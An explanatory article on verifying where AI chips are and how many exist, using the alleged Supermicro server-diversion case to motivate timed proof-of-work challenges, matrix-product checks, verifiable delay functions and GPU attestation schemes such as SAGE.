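# Verifying the location and count of AI chips with timed computation challenges and unique chip identifiers

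## What a chip count has to establish

AI chip verification means confirming, from outside, that a data centre holds the AI chips its operator claims. An AI chip (also called an accelerator, or a GPU, for graphics processing unit) is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Governments want to know where these chips are because they restrict who may buy them, and because an international agreement on AI might one day limit how many a country or company may run. Traditionally, someone visits the site, counts the machines and reads the serial numbers off the labels. A criminal case in New York partly concerns how such a visit can go wrong.

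### The dummy servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. The next two paragraphs describe only what the prosecutors allege.

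The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that three people sent servers with export-controlled GPUs to China through a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. The office also alleges that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them on, and that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the firm's purchases over the two years, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

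*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a 2026 summary of the indictment, recounts that the manufacturer's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical replicas, in rented warehouses, and had some ready for a company audit in August 2025. In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce came for a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the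 replicas and their boxes.

One defendant, Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Liaw's trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, though the new date comes from that report alone.

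Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the alleged conduct breached the company's policies and compliance controls and included efforts to get around export-control law. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was also investigating the company, and complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

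In *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, Gerut (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". That is hard to reconcile with a scheme that, if the prosecutors are right, ran for about two years and used a hair dryer to get through inspections. A criminal investigation eventually uncovered the scheme, but only after the servers were gone.

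### Five questions

A visitor who reads a serial number off a box and ticks a list is relying on the label to answer several questions at once. They come apart as soon as somebody wants to cheat:

1. Is the object a working chip of the claimed model?
2. Is it the particular chip that the exporter sold?
3. How many such chips are there?
4. Are they at the declared site?
5. Will they still be there next month?

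The replicas in the warehouse were at the declared site, in the right number, and carried the right serial numbers, but they could not compute. If every server there was a replica, powering on any one of them and running a test program would have exposed the deception. Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers, though, so they were not expected to be running. To test stored chips, somebody has to unpack at least a sample of them, power and cool them, and load software, which is much more work than reading stickers. A more careful cheat would also include real but older or cheaper GPUs, which would switch on normally. Catching them requires a test of speed or memory that only the claimed model can pass.

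A chip count has to establish that the buyer still has the specific chips he bought. A buyer who has resold his GPUs could borrow others of the same model for an inspection, and they would all pass a performance test. Serial numbers prevent this only if they cannot be moved from one chip to another. This is why there is interest in identifiers inside the silicon, such as numbers burned into the chip or secret keys stored there.

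The same chip can be counted twice if it is moved from one warehouse to another between inspections, or if it responds to a remote test under two identifiers. A timed computation challenge is meant to prevent this by setting more work than a smaller number of chips could finish before the deadline.

Location is the easiest thing to verify on a visit, because the inspector can see where the rack is, but the hardest to verify remotely. A correct answer sent over a network shows that some machine did the computation, but that machine may be in another country, with a relay at the declared site passing messages back and forth. Remote methods therefore time the replies, since a signal takes longer to travel farther.

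An inspection can show that chips are in a warehouse today, but not that they will still be there next month. Prosecutors date the $510 million of diversions to a few weeks in the spring of 2025, the company's audit to August and the Commerce Department's visit to December. A warehouse that really held its chips in April could have been empty by June, and neither check would have revealed this before August. This seems to me the best argument for remote checks, because even a fairly weak test has some value if a verifier can repeat it every week at little cost.

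The five answers also have to be about the same chips. If the inspector tests one server, reads the label on a second and takes the location from a third, the conclusion can be false even if every answer is true. Much of the difficulty in the technical schemes comes from showing that the answers are all about the same chips.

### What to count

A die is a small rectangle of silicon, cut from a wafer, that carries the circuits. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a package, usually with memory beside them, and the package connects them to a circuit board. A server is a complete computer. A common type of AI server holds eight GPU packages. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies many servers with electricity, cooling and a network.

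The indictment names Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. A U.S. Department of Justice announcement about a different case, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, describes the H100 and H200 as high-speed GPUs for AI and scientific computing, with civilian and military uses. The H100 and H200 each have one GPU die in the package, while the B200 has two that work together as one GPU.

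A server with eight B200s contains eight packages and sixteen dies. An operator who declares 16,000 "chips" should therefore have 2,000 of these servers if "chip" means a package, but only 1,000 if it means a die. If the term is left undefined, an operator who bought 2,000 servers could ship half of them away and still claim to be telling the truth. The package is the more convenient unit because customers order it as one GPU, so one AI chip is counted here as one package. A check that works on dies has to convert its result to packages.

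The public account of the Supermicro case does not establish how many chips were diverted. Prosecutors speak of "thousands" of dummy servers, while an FBI official, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, speaks of "hundreds of servers" diverted. The two figures may refer to different parts of the scheme. The losses are given in dollars, and neither announcement gives a number of GPUs. The crime does not depend on the exact count, but an inspectorate needs one to compare a site with a declaration.

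A chip count also needs a rule for broken chips. Every large data centre has some, and because they can't complete the tests, an honest operator will fall short of the declared number unless the rule allows for them.

### Prover and verifier

Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that tests it the verifier. Here the prover is the data centre operator that claims to hold certain chips, and the verifier is the regulator, exporter or inspectorate that checks the claim. Company-1 was a prover, while the manufacturer's compliance team and the Commerce Department were verifiers.

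Liaw and Chang, two of the people accused of deceiving the manufacturer's compliance team, worked for the manufacturer themselves, and the "friendly" auditor was supposed to be checking on its behalf. A procedure that depends on the honesty of whoever inspects the warehouse is only as reliable as that person. This is one reason to prefer evidence that a second party can check again later, far from the site. Three cryptographic tools help to produce such evidence.

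A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. For a good hash function, there is no known practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. A verifier can therefore check a very large result by comparing two short strings.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message.

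Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), signed with a key held in the chip. The verifier normally sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the prover cannot replay an old reply. If the key cannot leave the chip, the signature ties the identity to that chip, unlike a sticker, which can be moved to another. Attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is, because a genuine chip can sign equally well in Shenzhen or Singapore.

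### "At least N" and "no more than N"

In export enforcement, a seller or government wants to know that a buyer still has the chips it was allowed to receive. A dishonest buyer, the prover in this case, has fewer chips than he claims because he has resold some. The verifier needs to establish that at least N chips are at the location being checked, which is a lower bound on the count. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips for this purpose.

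An international agreement that limited computing power would create the opposite incentive. A dishonest party would have more chips than it declared and would want to hide the surplus, so the verifier would need to establish an upper bound, that no more than N chips are present.

It is easier to prove a minimum number of working chips at a site than a maximum. A prover can show that there are at least 1,000 by running the challenge on 1,000 chips, and if the test is sound, 900 chips will not be enough to pass. But an operator with 1,500 chips can pass the same test while leaving 500 idle. No challenge, however well designed, can rule out additional idle chips. An upper bound requires other evidence, from a search of the site, measurements of its electricity supply, or records of who made and bought the chips.

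Records offer a way to get an upper bound out of lower bounds. Suppose a registry (the record of which chips exist, with their identifiers, holders and declared places) shows that T chips exist in total, and that tests at the declared sites establish at least L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The number of chips anywhere else is then at most

T − (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + …).

If a registry lists 100,000 chips and tests confirm 90,000 at declared sites, no more than 10,000 can be hidden. This limit holds only if the registry is complete, and chips from a factory that doesn't report its production would be missing from it. The tests must also run at the same time or identify each chip. Otherwise, the operator can move a batch between sites and have it counted twice.

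Weak tests cause a problem here that they do not cause for an exporter. Suppose that, of a known total of 100,000 chips, 95,000 are at declared sites, but the tests can confirm only 90,000 because of their margins for error. Only 5,000 chips are elsewhere, but the verifier cannot rule out as many as 10,000. Each chip that an honest operator has but cannot prove it has adds one to the number that might be hidden.

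### Where the proposal was set out

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of research problems, is an early statement of the technical programme. It sorts the problems by what a governing body wants to do (such as assess, verify or secure) and by the target (data, computing hardware, models or deployed systems). It lists verification of chip location under hardware verification, alongside verification of the workloads that chips run, and lists tamper-resistant hardware under security.

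Reuel and colleagues proposed proof-of-work challenges for co-located chips (chips at the same site) and listed chip IDs that are hard to spoof as an open problem. The two ideas complement each other fairly well. A proof of work is an answer whose correctness shows that a certain amount of computation was probably done. It doesn't show which chips did the computation, so borrowed chips can pass. An ID would identify a particular chip, though it wouldn't show whether the rest of the consignment is at the same site.

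The catalogue describes many of its tools as hypothetical and speculative, and does not claim that they can be built. It also warns that hardware for monitoring large AI developers could be used to spy on legitimate users of the same chips. Of its two suggestions, proof of work requires less from the manufacturer. An unspoofable ID has to be built into the chip at the factory, whereas a verifier with a suitable program and a clock can send a computation to GPUs that are already deployed.

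## How a timed challenge counts chips

A verifier runs a timed computation challenge in six steps:

1. The verifier and the prover agree on the program, the deadline and the number of chips to test. The operator pauses other work on those chips.
2. The verifier draws a long random number, the seed, which the prover cannot predict.
3. The verifier sends the seed to the data centre and starts a clock.
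4. Each chip combines the seed with its own position on a list (1, 2, 3 and so on) to get an input that no other chip has, and computes an answer from it.
5. The prover returns the answers. The verifier ignores any that arrive after the deadline and checks the rest.
6. The verifier divides the work behind the correct answers by the most that one chip could have done in the time. The result is the smallest number of chips that can have taken part.

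The operator can divide the work among the chips in any way, because the count comes from the total work done. The method therefore needs no chip identifiers.

### From junk mail to proofs of work

The idea began as a remedy for spam. Dwork and Naor (1993), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a mail program should accept a message only if the sender had computed a moderately difficult function of its text, destination and time. In one of their illustrations, the function takes ten seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay. A million advertisements would occupy one computer for about 116 days, so sending them all in a day would take at least 116 computers. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how many computers someone has, though that was not Dwork and Naor's aim.

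They required that the function be moderately easy to compute, that computing many values take about as much work per value as computing one, and that anyone be able to check a value easily. One of their candidates was the square root of a number modulo a large prime, which means using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by the prime. Checking a root takes one multiplication, while finding one takes at least about a thousand by any method they knew, for a prime of the length they suggested.

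Jakobsson and Juels (1999), in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, the paper that Reuel and colleagues cite for their proposal about co-located chips, supplied a definition. They let the start time be the moment when the verifier sends its first message, and the completion time the moment when the last round of messages ends. A proof of work is then (w, p)-hard if the following holds for every prover with memory limited to m: when the prover performs at most w steps of computation between the start and completion times, the verifier accepts with probability at most

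p + o(m/poly(l)).

Here l is a security parameter, such as the length of a random input, and the last term becomes negligible as l grows. The prover may do any amount of computation before the start time, so the definition covers only tasks in which computing in advance is of no real use. This restriction is important for counting chips.

In Jakobsson and Juels's worked example, the verifier picks a random string, computes its hash, and sends the prover the hash and all but the last k bits of the string. If the hash function is good, the prover can only try the 2^k possible endings. After w tries and a final guess, its chance of success is (w + 1)/2^k. Jakobsson and Juels give 1/(2^k − w), but that is only the chance that the final guess is right once all w tries have failed. When k = 20, there are about a million endings, and a prover that tries half of them has a one in two chance of success,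 while their formula gives about 1 in 524,000. A verifier who relied on their formula would greatly overestimate the work behind a correct answer.

Jakobsson and Juels also describe earlier work by Cai and colleagues on "uncheatable benchmarks", tasks meant to stop computer makers from exaggerating the speed of their machines. An inspector with a rack of GPUs has a similar problem, but already has a fair idea of how fast the chips are and wants to know how many there are.

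### The counting bound

Let W be the number of units of work in the task, T the time allowed, and r the highest rate at which any one chip can do the work. A chip completes at most rT units before the deadline, so N chips complete at most NrT. If the prover has completed all W units, NrT must be at least W, and therefore

N ≥ W/(rT).

For example, if a task of 6 million units of work is finished within the 600-second deadline and no chip can do more than 10 units a second, at least 1,000 chips took part.

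In practice the verifier has to make two allowances. One is for broken chips: the verifier sets the task at a fraction f of what the claimed number of chips should manage. The verifier also has to assume some ordinary rate r₀ per chip, and a cheating prover may do better with cleverer software or a higher clock speed. The speed advantage, a, is the ratio of the fastest rate that a cheating prover could reach per chip to the rate that the verifier assumed. If the prover claims N₀ chips, then W = fN₀r₀T and r = ar₀. Putting these into the bound gives

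N ≥ (f/a) × N₀.

Suppose an operator claims 10,000 chips, the verifier sets the task at 95% of their assumed capacity, and the operator's speed advantage, a, is 1.10. Passing then proves only that at least about 8,640 chips took part (0.95/1.10 × 10,000). An operator who had sold 1,360 of the chips could still pass. The 5% allowance for broken chips accounts for 500 of these and the speed advantage for the rest.

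| Speed advantage a | Chips proved, of 10,000 claimed (f = 0.95) | Chips that could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 1.10 | 8,640 | 1,360 |
| 1.25 | 7,600 | 2,400 |
| 1.50 | 6,330 | 3,670 |
| 2.00 | 4,750 | 5,250 |

The verifier can reduce the first allowance by inspecting the broken chips separately. It can reduce the second only by choosing a computation that the prover cannot speed up much, and which computations qualify depends on how GPUs work. The bound also assumes that only chips of the claimed model did the work. If the prover might own a newer GPU that is twice as fast, r must be that GPU's speed.

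Network delay weakens the bound slightly. Jakobsson and Juels assume for simplicity that messages take no time, but in practice the measured time includes sending the seed to the data centre and the answers back. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), which uses timed puzzles to detect whether a GPU is busy, subtracts a fixed allowance for delay from each measured time. A prover with a faster connection than the verifier assumed could use the difference for computing, so a verifier who subtracts such an allowance should add it to T in the bound. An allowance of 0.2 seconds is 10% of a two-second test but only about 0.03% of a ten-minute one, which is a reason to prefer long tests.

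### All chips at once, with a fresh seed

The verifier has to send all the work to all of the operator's data centres at the same moment, with one deadline. If the verifier tested the chips one after another, the operator could forward every challenge to a single working GPU, which could answer for all 10,000. Ten successive tests of 1,000 chips each, with the same allowances as before, would prove only that about 864 chips exist, because the same 864 chips could have done all ten tests.

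Simultaneous tests are useful only if two tasks take twice as much computation as one. Dwork and Naor's requirement about computing many values was meant to ensure this, and Jakobsson and Juels turned it into a condition they call independence, under which a prover should save no computation by mixing two proofs of work together. If a task fails this condition, the prover may not have to perform all of the task's nominal W.

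The seed has to be fresh because a prover who learns it early can start early. If the prover has the seed for a time E before the clock starts, the bound falls to W/(r(T + E)). In the example, a leak ten minutes before a ten-minute test would halve the number of chips proved, to about 4,320, and a leak an hour before would reduce it to about 1,230. If the verifier used the same seed twice, the prover could resend its old answers.

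Jakobsson and Juels found this weakness in Dwork and Naor's own scheme, which built each puzzle from the addresses and the time of sending. A spammer knows these in advance, so he could spend weeks preparing puzzles for one large mailing. Jakobsson and Juels concluded that the random input has to come from a source the prover cannot effectively control.

An unpredictable input does not help if the prover can prepare for every possible one. Dwork and Naor give the example of a puzzle in which the user must find which numbers from a fixed list add up to a given total. Finding a solution from scratch is slow, but a user who first processes the list and stores the results can then solve the puzzle much faster for any total. A chip challenge should therefore derive as much of its data as possible from the seed.

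### How luck averages out

In a hash puzzle, the prover looks for an input that, when hashed together with the seed, gives a value below a target number. Each try has the same small probability of success, regardless of earlier tries, so a lucky prover may finish in a fraction of the usual time. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Monfared and colleagues saw this pattern in 1,000 solutions on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre GPU.

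A single puzzle is almost useless for counting chips. If the deadline equals the average solving time for all the claimed chips, an honest operator passes 63% of the time, and one who has sold half of the chips still passes 39% of the time. With k independent puzzles, the average total time is proportional to k, but the standard deviation of the total is proportional to √k. The standard deviation is therefore about 1/√k of the average, or 10% for 100 puzzles, 1% for 10,000 and 0.1% for a million.

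Suppose the prover in the example has only 8,600 chips and runs each at the full speed advantage of 1.10. Its capacity is then about 0.4% below what the task needs. If the verifier divides the task into 10,000 puzzles, the prover still has about a one-in-three chance of passing by luck. Dividing the same work into a million easier puzzles reduces that chance to roughly 1 in 80,000.

Monfared and colleagues recommend at least about 20 puzzles for their test, which may be enough to detect that a GPU is busy with something else but would be far too few to count chips. Their procedure accepts the prover unless the total time is improbably long for a GPU that meets the minimum rate. With 20 puzzles and a 5% significance level, a prover with only 72% of the minimum rate would pass about half the time. The procedure limits the chance of rejecting an honest prover who is unlucky, but a verifier who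 wants to prove a minimum number of chips needs to limit the chance of accepting a cheat who is lucky. For this purpose, Monfared and colleagues also give a formula for a lower confidence limit on the prover's rate, calculated from the number of puzzles solved in a fixed time.

### Checking without repeating the work

A verifier who had to repeat the computation would need a data centre as large as the prover's. Hash puzzles largely avoid this problem. Monfared and colleagues used puzzles in which about one try in 17 million succeeded, but the verifier needs only one hash to check a solution.

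AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a good test of them should probably do the same. Suppose the prover must multiply two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C as the product. The standard method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a product without repeating it. The verifier draws a random column vector x of n numbers, multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times x. Each of these three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications, so the check takes 3n², which is fewer than the full product by a factor of n/3. For n = 16,384, that factor is about 5,500.

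A small example shows how the check can catch or miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If x is (0, 1), then A(Bx) is (22, 50) while Cx is (22, 51), so the verifier detects the error. If x is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the verifier misses it.

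*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes a proof that a random vector x of zeros and ones exposes any wrong matrix product at least half the time. If C is not the product of A and B, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Changing the kth number of x from 0 to 1 then changes the jth number of Dx, so whatever the rest of x is, at least one of the two choices makes that number nonzero and exposes the error.

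Using twenty such vectors reduces the chance of missing an error to about one in a million, but it also reduces the saving to a factor of about 270. Drawing the numbers in x from a larger range works better. If all the arithmetic is done modulo a prime q, and the verifier draws each number at random from 0 to q − 1, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/q (*Maverick*, 2026). With a prime of about 2 billion, one vector is enough, so the verifier keeps the whole saving.

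The prover has to fix C before learning x. Otherwise it could compute A(Bx), which takes little computation, and make up any matrix that gives the same result when multiplied by x. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which offers the check as an option in a cryptographic system, fixes the matrices first for this reason.

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in multiplications. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed the check with ten vectors on an H100. At n = 16,384 it took 1.06% of the time of the product itself, about six times the 0.18% expected from the number of multiplications. The GPU multiplies large matrices at nearly full speed, but during the check it mostly waits for data from memory. At this size even a matrix of one-byte numbers is several times larger than the H100's 50-megabyte cache, so any later check has to read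 the data from memory again, as *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains. A verifier who checked every product this way would need about 106 chips to keep up with the prover's 10,000.

### Rounding and the size of the answers

GPUs normally do AI work in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. The result of a long sum therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, and A(Bx) may differ from Cx even when the chip works correctly. Veit compared products from an H100 and an AMD MI300X with a more precise calculation. At n = 16,384, the entries differed from the more precise values by up to about 0.005.

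If the verifier accepts small differences, it also accepts small errors. In Veit's tests, the check missed every error up to half the tolerance and caught every error at least 1.5 times the tolerance. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance at three times the rounding error measured for each device and level of precision. That tolerance suits a laboratory looking for faulty results, but a cheating prover would look for the fastest approximate calculation that stays within it. Tests at lower precision need a wider tolerance.

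Using integers avoids the problem. If the entries of A and B are 8-bit integers, each entry of the product is a sum of 16,384 terms, each at most 16,384 in absolute value. The sum therefore cannot exceed about 268 million in absolute value and fits in a 32-bit integer without rounding, so the verifier can require exact equality.

The other difficulty is that the answers are too large to send back in time. A product with n = 16,384 has 268 million entries, or about 1.07 gigabytes at four bytes each. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would finish about 34,000 such products in ten minutes. Ten thousand of these chips would produce about 366 million gigabytes of answers, more than any data centre could send out before the deadline.

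Monfared and colleagues address this by having the GPU return only some of its matrix products. The GPU derives pairs of matrices from the seed, multiplies each pair and hashes the product. It returns the product only if the hash falls below a target. If the GPUs return one product in 1,024 on average, 10,000 chips still have to send about 360,000 gigabytes. Returning one in 32,768 reduces this to about 11,000 gigabytes, but the chips then return only about 10,400 products in total, so random variation in that number rises from under 0.2% to 1%.

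A lottery of this kind is also unsafe with rounded arithmetic, so exact arithmetic seems essential for counting chips. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the prover can compute one product correctly, alter its last few digits over and over, and hash each version until one wins. Every version would pass the check, so the verifier could believe the prover did a thousand multiplications when it did only one. Monfared and colleagues recommend modular arithmetic to avoid rounding, with a tolerance as the fallback, but the tests they report used floating-point numbers.

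Alternatively, the prover can send only a short hash of each product before the deadline. The verifier then picks some of the products at random and asks for them in full. The prover doesn't need to store the products, because it can recompute each one in a fraction of a second. If a tenth of the hashes were fake, a check of 100 products would miss all the fakes about once in 38,000 attempts. A check of 1,000 products would almost always find a fake even if only 1% of the hashes were fake. It would require the prover to send only about 1,070 gigabytes, and the transfer could be slow.

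### Why a sequential task cannot count chips

Some computations cannot be divided among chips, so timing them does not show how many chips a prover has. Suppose the task is to square a number modulo a large N, square the result, and continue for a billion steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so 10,000 chips finish no sooner than one equally fast chip. If the prover meets the deadline, the verifier learns only that the prover has at least one fast enough chip. Jakobsson and Juels mention an early use of such tasks, the "time-lock puzzle" of Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, which keeps a message secret for a chosen time however many computers the reader owns.

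The verifier can make the challenge count chips again by setting many separate chains of squarings, which different chips can work on at the same time. A single GPU can also run many chains at once (Monfared and colleagues ran 256 on a T4), so to convert the number of chains into a number of chips, the verifier has to know how many chains the fastest possible GPU could complete before the deadline. This is the same rT as in the bound.

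### What a challenge costs

A ten-minute test of 10,000 chips takes about 1,670 chip-hours. If the verifier repeats it every week, the operator loses about 87,000 chip-hours a year, or 0.1% of the data centre's capacity.

Interrupting the chips' work may take up more chip time than the test. If the operator needs ten minutes to save the work and another ten to resume it, the total rises to 5,000 chip-hours. Shortening the test to one minute would then reduce the total only to 3,500 chip-hours, and would make any network delay ten times as large relative to the length of the test.

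Dwork and Naor regretted that their computation served only as a deterrent. Jakobsson and Juels put such work to a second use in their "bread pudding protocols", named after a dish that reuses stale bread. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), by Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, goes further and describes a proof of work based on matrix products that the prover chooses and wants anyway. Its running time is 1 + o(1) times that of ordinary multiplication, so the relative overhead approaches zero as the matrices grow. If a verifier could adapt this to a whole data centre, the operator could keep training a model during the test and would lose only the overhead. However, the bound is for very large matrices and doesn't establish how large the overhead would be on real GPUs.

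## Which computations test a GPU well

The counting bound depends on r, the fastest rate at which any one chip could do the work, so a verifier needs a computation that nobody can do much faster than expected.

The program should keep the whole chip busy. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 small processors called streaming multiprocessors. Each contains CUDA cores, which do ordinary arithmetic, and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices. If a program used only half of the multiprocessors, a prover could run two copies of it on each chip and pass with half as many chips, a speed advantage, a, of 2.

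The running time should also vary little from one run to the next. The more it varies, the later the verifier has to set the deadline so that an honest operator's chip can pass on a slow run, and a cheat can use the extra time for something else.

It is harder to rule out a faster way to get the same answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If a prover splits large matrices into four blocks and applies his method to the blocks, it saves an eighth of the multiplications, so a could be as high as 8/7, or 1.14, before counting the extra additions. A verifier can probably remove this advantage by using 8-bit integers over their full range. Strassen's method adds blocks together before multiplying them, and the sum of two 8-bit numbers can need nine bits, which is too many for the tensor cores' fast 8-bit mode.

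There may still be shortcuts that nobody has found. The protocol in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* is secure only if a certain set of related random equations is hard to solve, which nobody has proved. Most practical proofs of work depend on a similar unproven assumption.

Finally, the claimed GPU should be better at the task than anything a cheat might use instead. SHA-256, the hash function behind Bitcoin, fails this requirement because a Bitcoin-mining machine computes it roughly ten thousand times as fast as a GPU. If the verifier's puzzles suited the machine's input format, a cheat could use one such machine to imitate a whole data centre. Older GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs) are less powerful substitutes, but they are cheap.

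### Four timed tests on two GPUs

Monfared and colleagues built their tests for busy GPUs around four parts of a GPU's work. They assumed that the owner might have altered both the host computer and the GPU's firmware. A verifier who counts chips could use the same programs.

Their hash puzzle uses Argon2, a hash function that needs a lot of memory (1 MB per thread in their tests), which makes mining hardware less useful for solving it. They ran the puzzle on a T4 GPU, first by itself, then alongside a small language model using about 2 GB of the GPU's memory, and then alongside a larger one using about 9 GB. The puzzles took longer to solve when the model was larger.

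The sequential test uses a verifiable delay function, a slow sequential computation whose answer anyone can check quickly. Here it is the repeated squaring of the time-lock puzzle: k squarings of a number x modulo a large number M give

y = x^(2^k) mod M.

For example, with x = 2, M = 77 and k = 10, the successive squares are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so y is 16. In Benjamin Wesolowski's well-known method of checking y, the verifier waits for y and then sends a random prime p. The prover divides 2^k by p to get a quotient d and a remainder s, and returns z = x^d mod M. The verifier works out s, which is easy even for a very large k, and checks that z^p × x^s equals y modulo M. If p is 5 in the example, then 2^10 = 1,024 = 5 × 204 + 4, so d is 204, s is 4 and z is 71. The verifier then finds that 71^5 × 2^4 mod 77 is 16, which matches y.

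The prover must not know the factors of M. Someone who knew that 77 is 7 × 11 could divide the exponent, 1,024, by 6 × 10, keep only the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16, which takes two squarings instead of ten. A single verifier can choose two secret primes, multiply them to get M, and use this shortcut to check the answer. The proof is more useful when several inspectorates have to check the same answer and do not trust one another with the factors.

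Monfared and colleagues timed each chain length 100 times on the T4. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings and varied far less than the time for the hash puzzles. Squaring large integers uses the CUDA cores, so the test slowed down when a language model was also using them. But it leaves the tensor cores idle, and a CPU core generally finishes a single chain sooner than a GPU thread. I would use it to check a chip's speed, but not to count AI chips.

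The matrix test used an H100 instead and multiplied 32,768 × 32,768 matrices. Each product takes about 70 trillion operations, nearly all of them on the tensor cores. The times again followed the exponential pattern of a lottery, and larger language models caused longer delays.

In the memory test, also on the H100, the verifier first places a 60 GB block of random data in the GPU's memory. At a random moment within the next two minutes, the verifier sends a fresh number, and the GPU has to return a hash that depends on both the number and the block. Across 550 measurements, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host computer's memory than when it was in the GPU's own. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit beside the block, so part of the block spilled into the host's memory, and the verifier could detect this from the delay.

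Monfared and colleagues also measured the tests' overhead during ten minutes of normal use. The three computing tests noticeably increased power draw, and the hash and squaring tests visibly slowed the language model. The memory test did neither, but it took up 60 of the H100's 80 GB, which would be a problem for an operator whose model needs more than the remaining 20 GB.

These results show that a busy GPU answers later than an idle one of the same model. To count chips, a verifier would also need to know how an H100 compares with an A100 or other hardware a prover might use, but Monfared and colleagues report timings for each test on only one model. They call their measurements heuristic indicators. They set no thresholds for particular hardware and did not measure how often a test would reject an honest operator or accept a dishonest one. They also rate the difficulty of having other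 hardware do the matrix test as very high in the text but medium in the summary table.

### SAGE

The most carefully engineered timed test of a GPU is a few years older. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, wanted a customer to be able to run a program on a GPU and know that nobody had altered it, even if an attacker controlled the computer's operating system. They call this attestation, though it relies on timing and not on a secret key in the chip. It works as follows:

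1. The verifier is a program in a protected area of the CPU on the same machine. It copies a checksum program into a 524,288-byte buffer in the GPU's memory and fills the rest of the buffer with pseudo-random numbers.
2. It sends a different random challenge to each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors and starts a clock.
3. Each multiprocessor runs 2,048 threads, which are parallel copies of the program. Each thread gets 32 registers (the chip's fastest storage), so together they use all 65,536 registers on the multiprocessor.
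4. Each thread uses its current checksum to choose an address in the buffer, reads the number there and adds it to the checksum. The buffer contains the program itself, so an altered program gives a different checksum.
5. A read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. While waiting, the thread does additions and bit shifts, alternating between two arithmetic circuits so that neither has time to spare.
6. The thread writes part of the checksum into one of its own instructions, which changes what that instruction does next time.
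7. After many rounds, the GPU adds up the threads' checksums and returns the total. The verifier repeats the calculation on the CPU and accepts the total if it is correct and arrived in time.

An attacker could keep a clean copy of the original program and redirect the reads to it. He can't predict the addresses, so he would have to check every read, which takes time. The self-modifying instruction protects against a related trick, in which the attacker runs an altered program elsewhere in memory while computing the checksum of the original. He would have to make each of the instruction's changes in both places.

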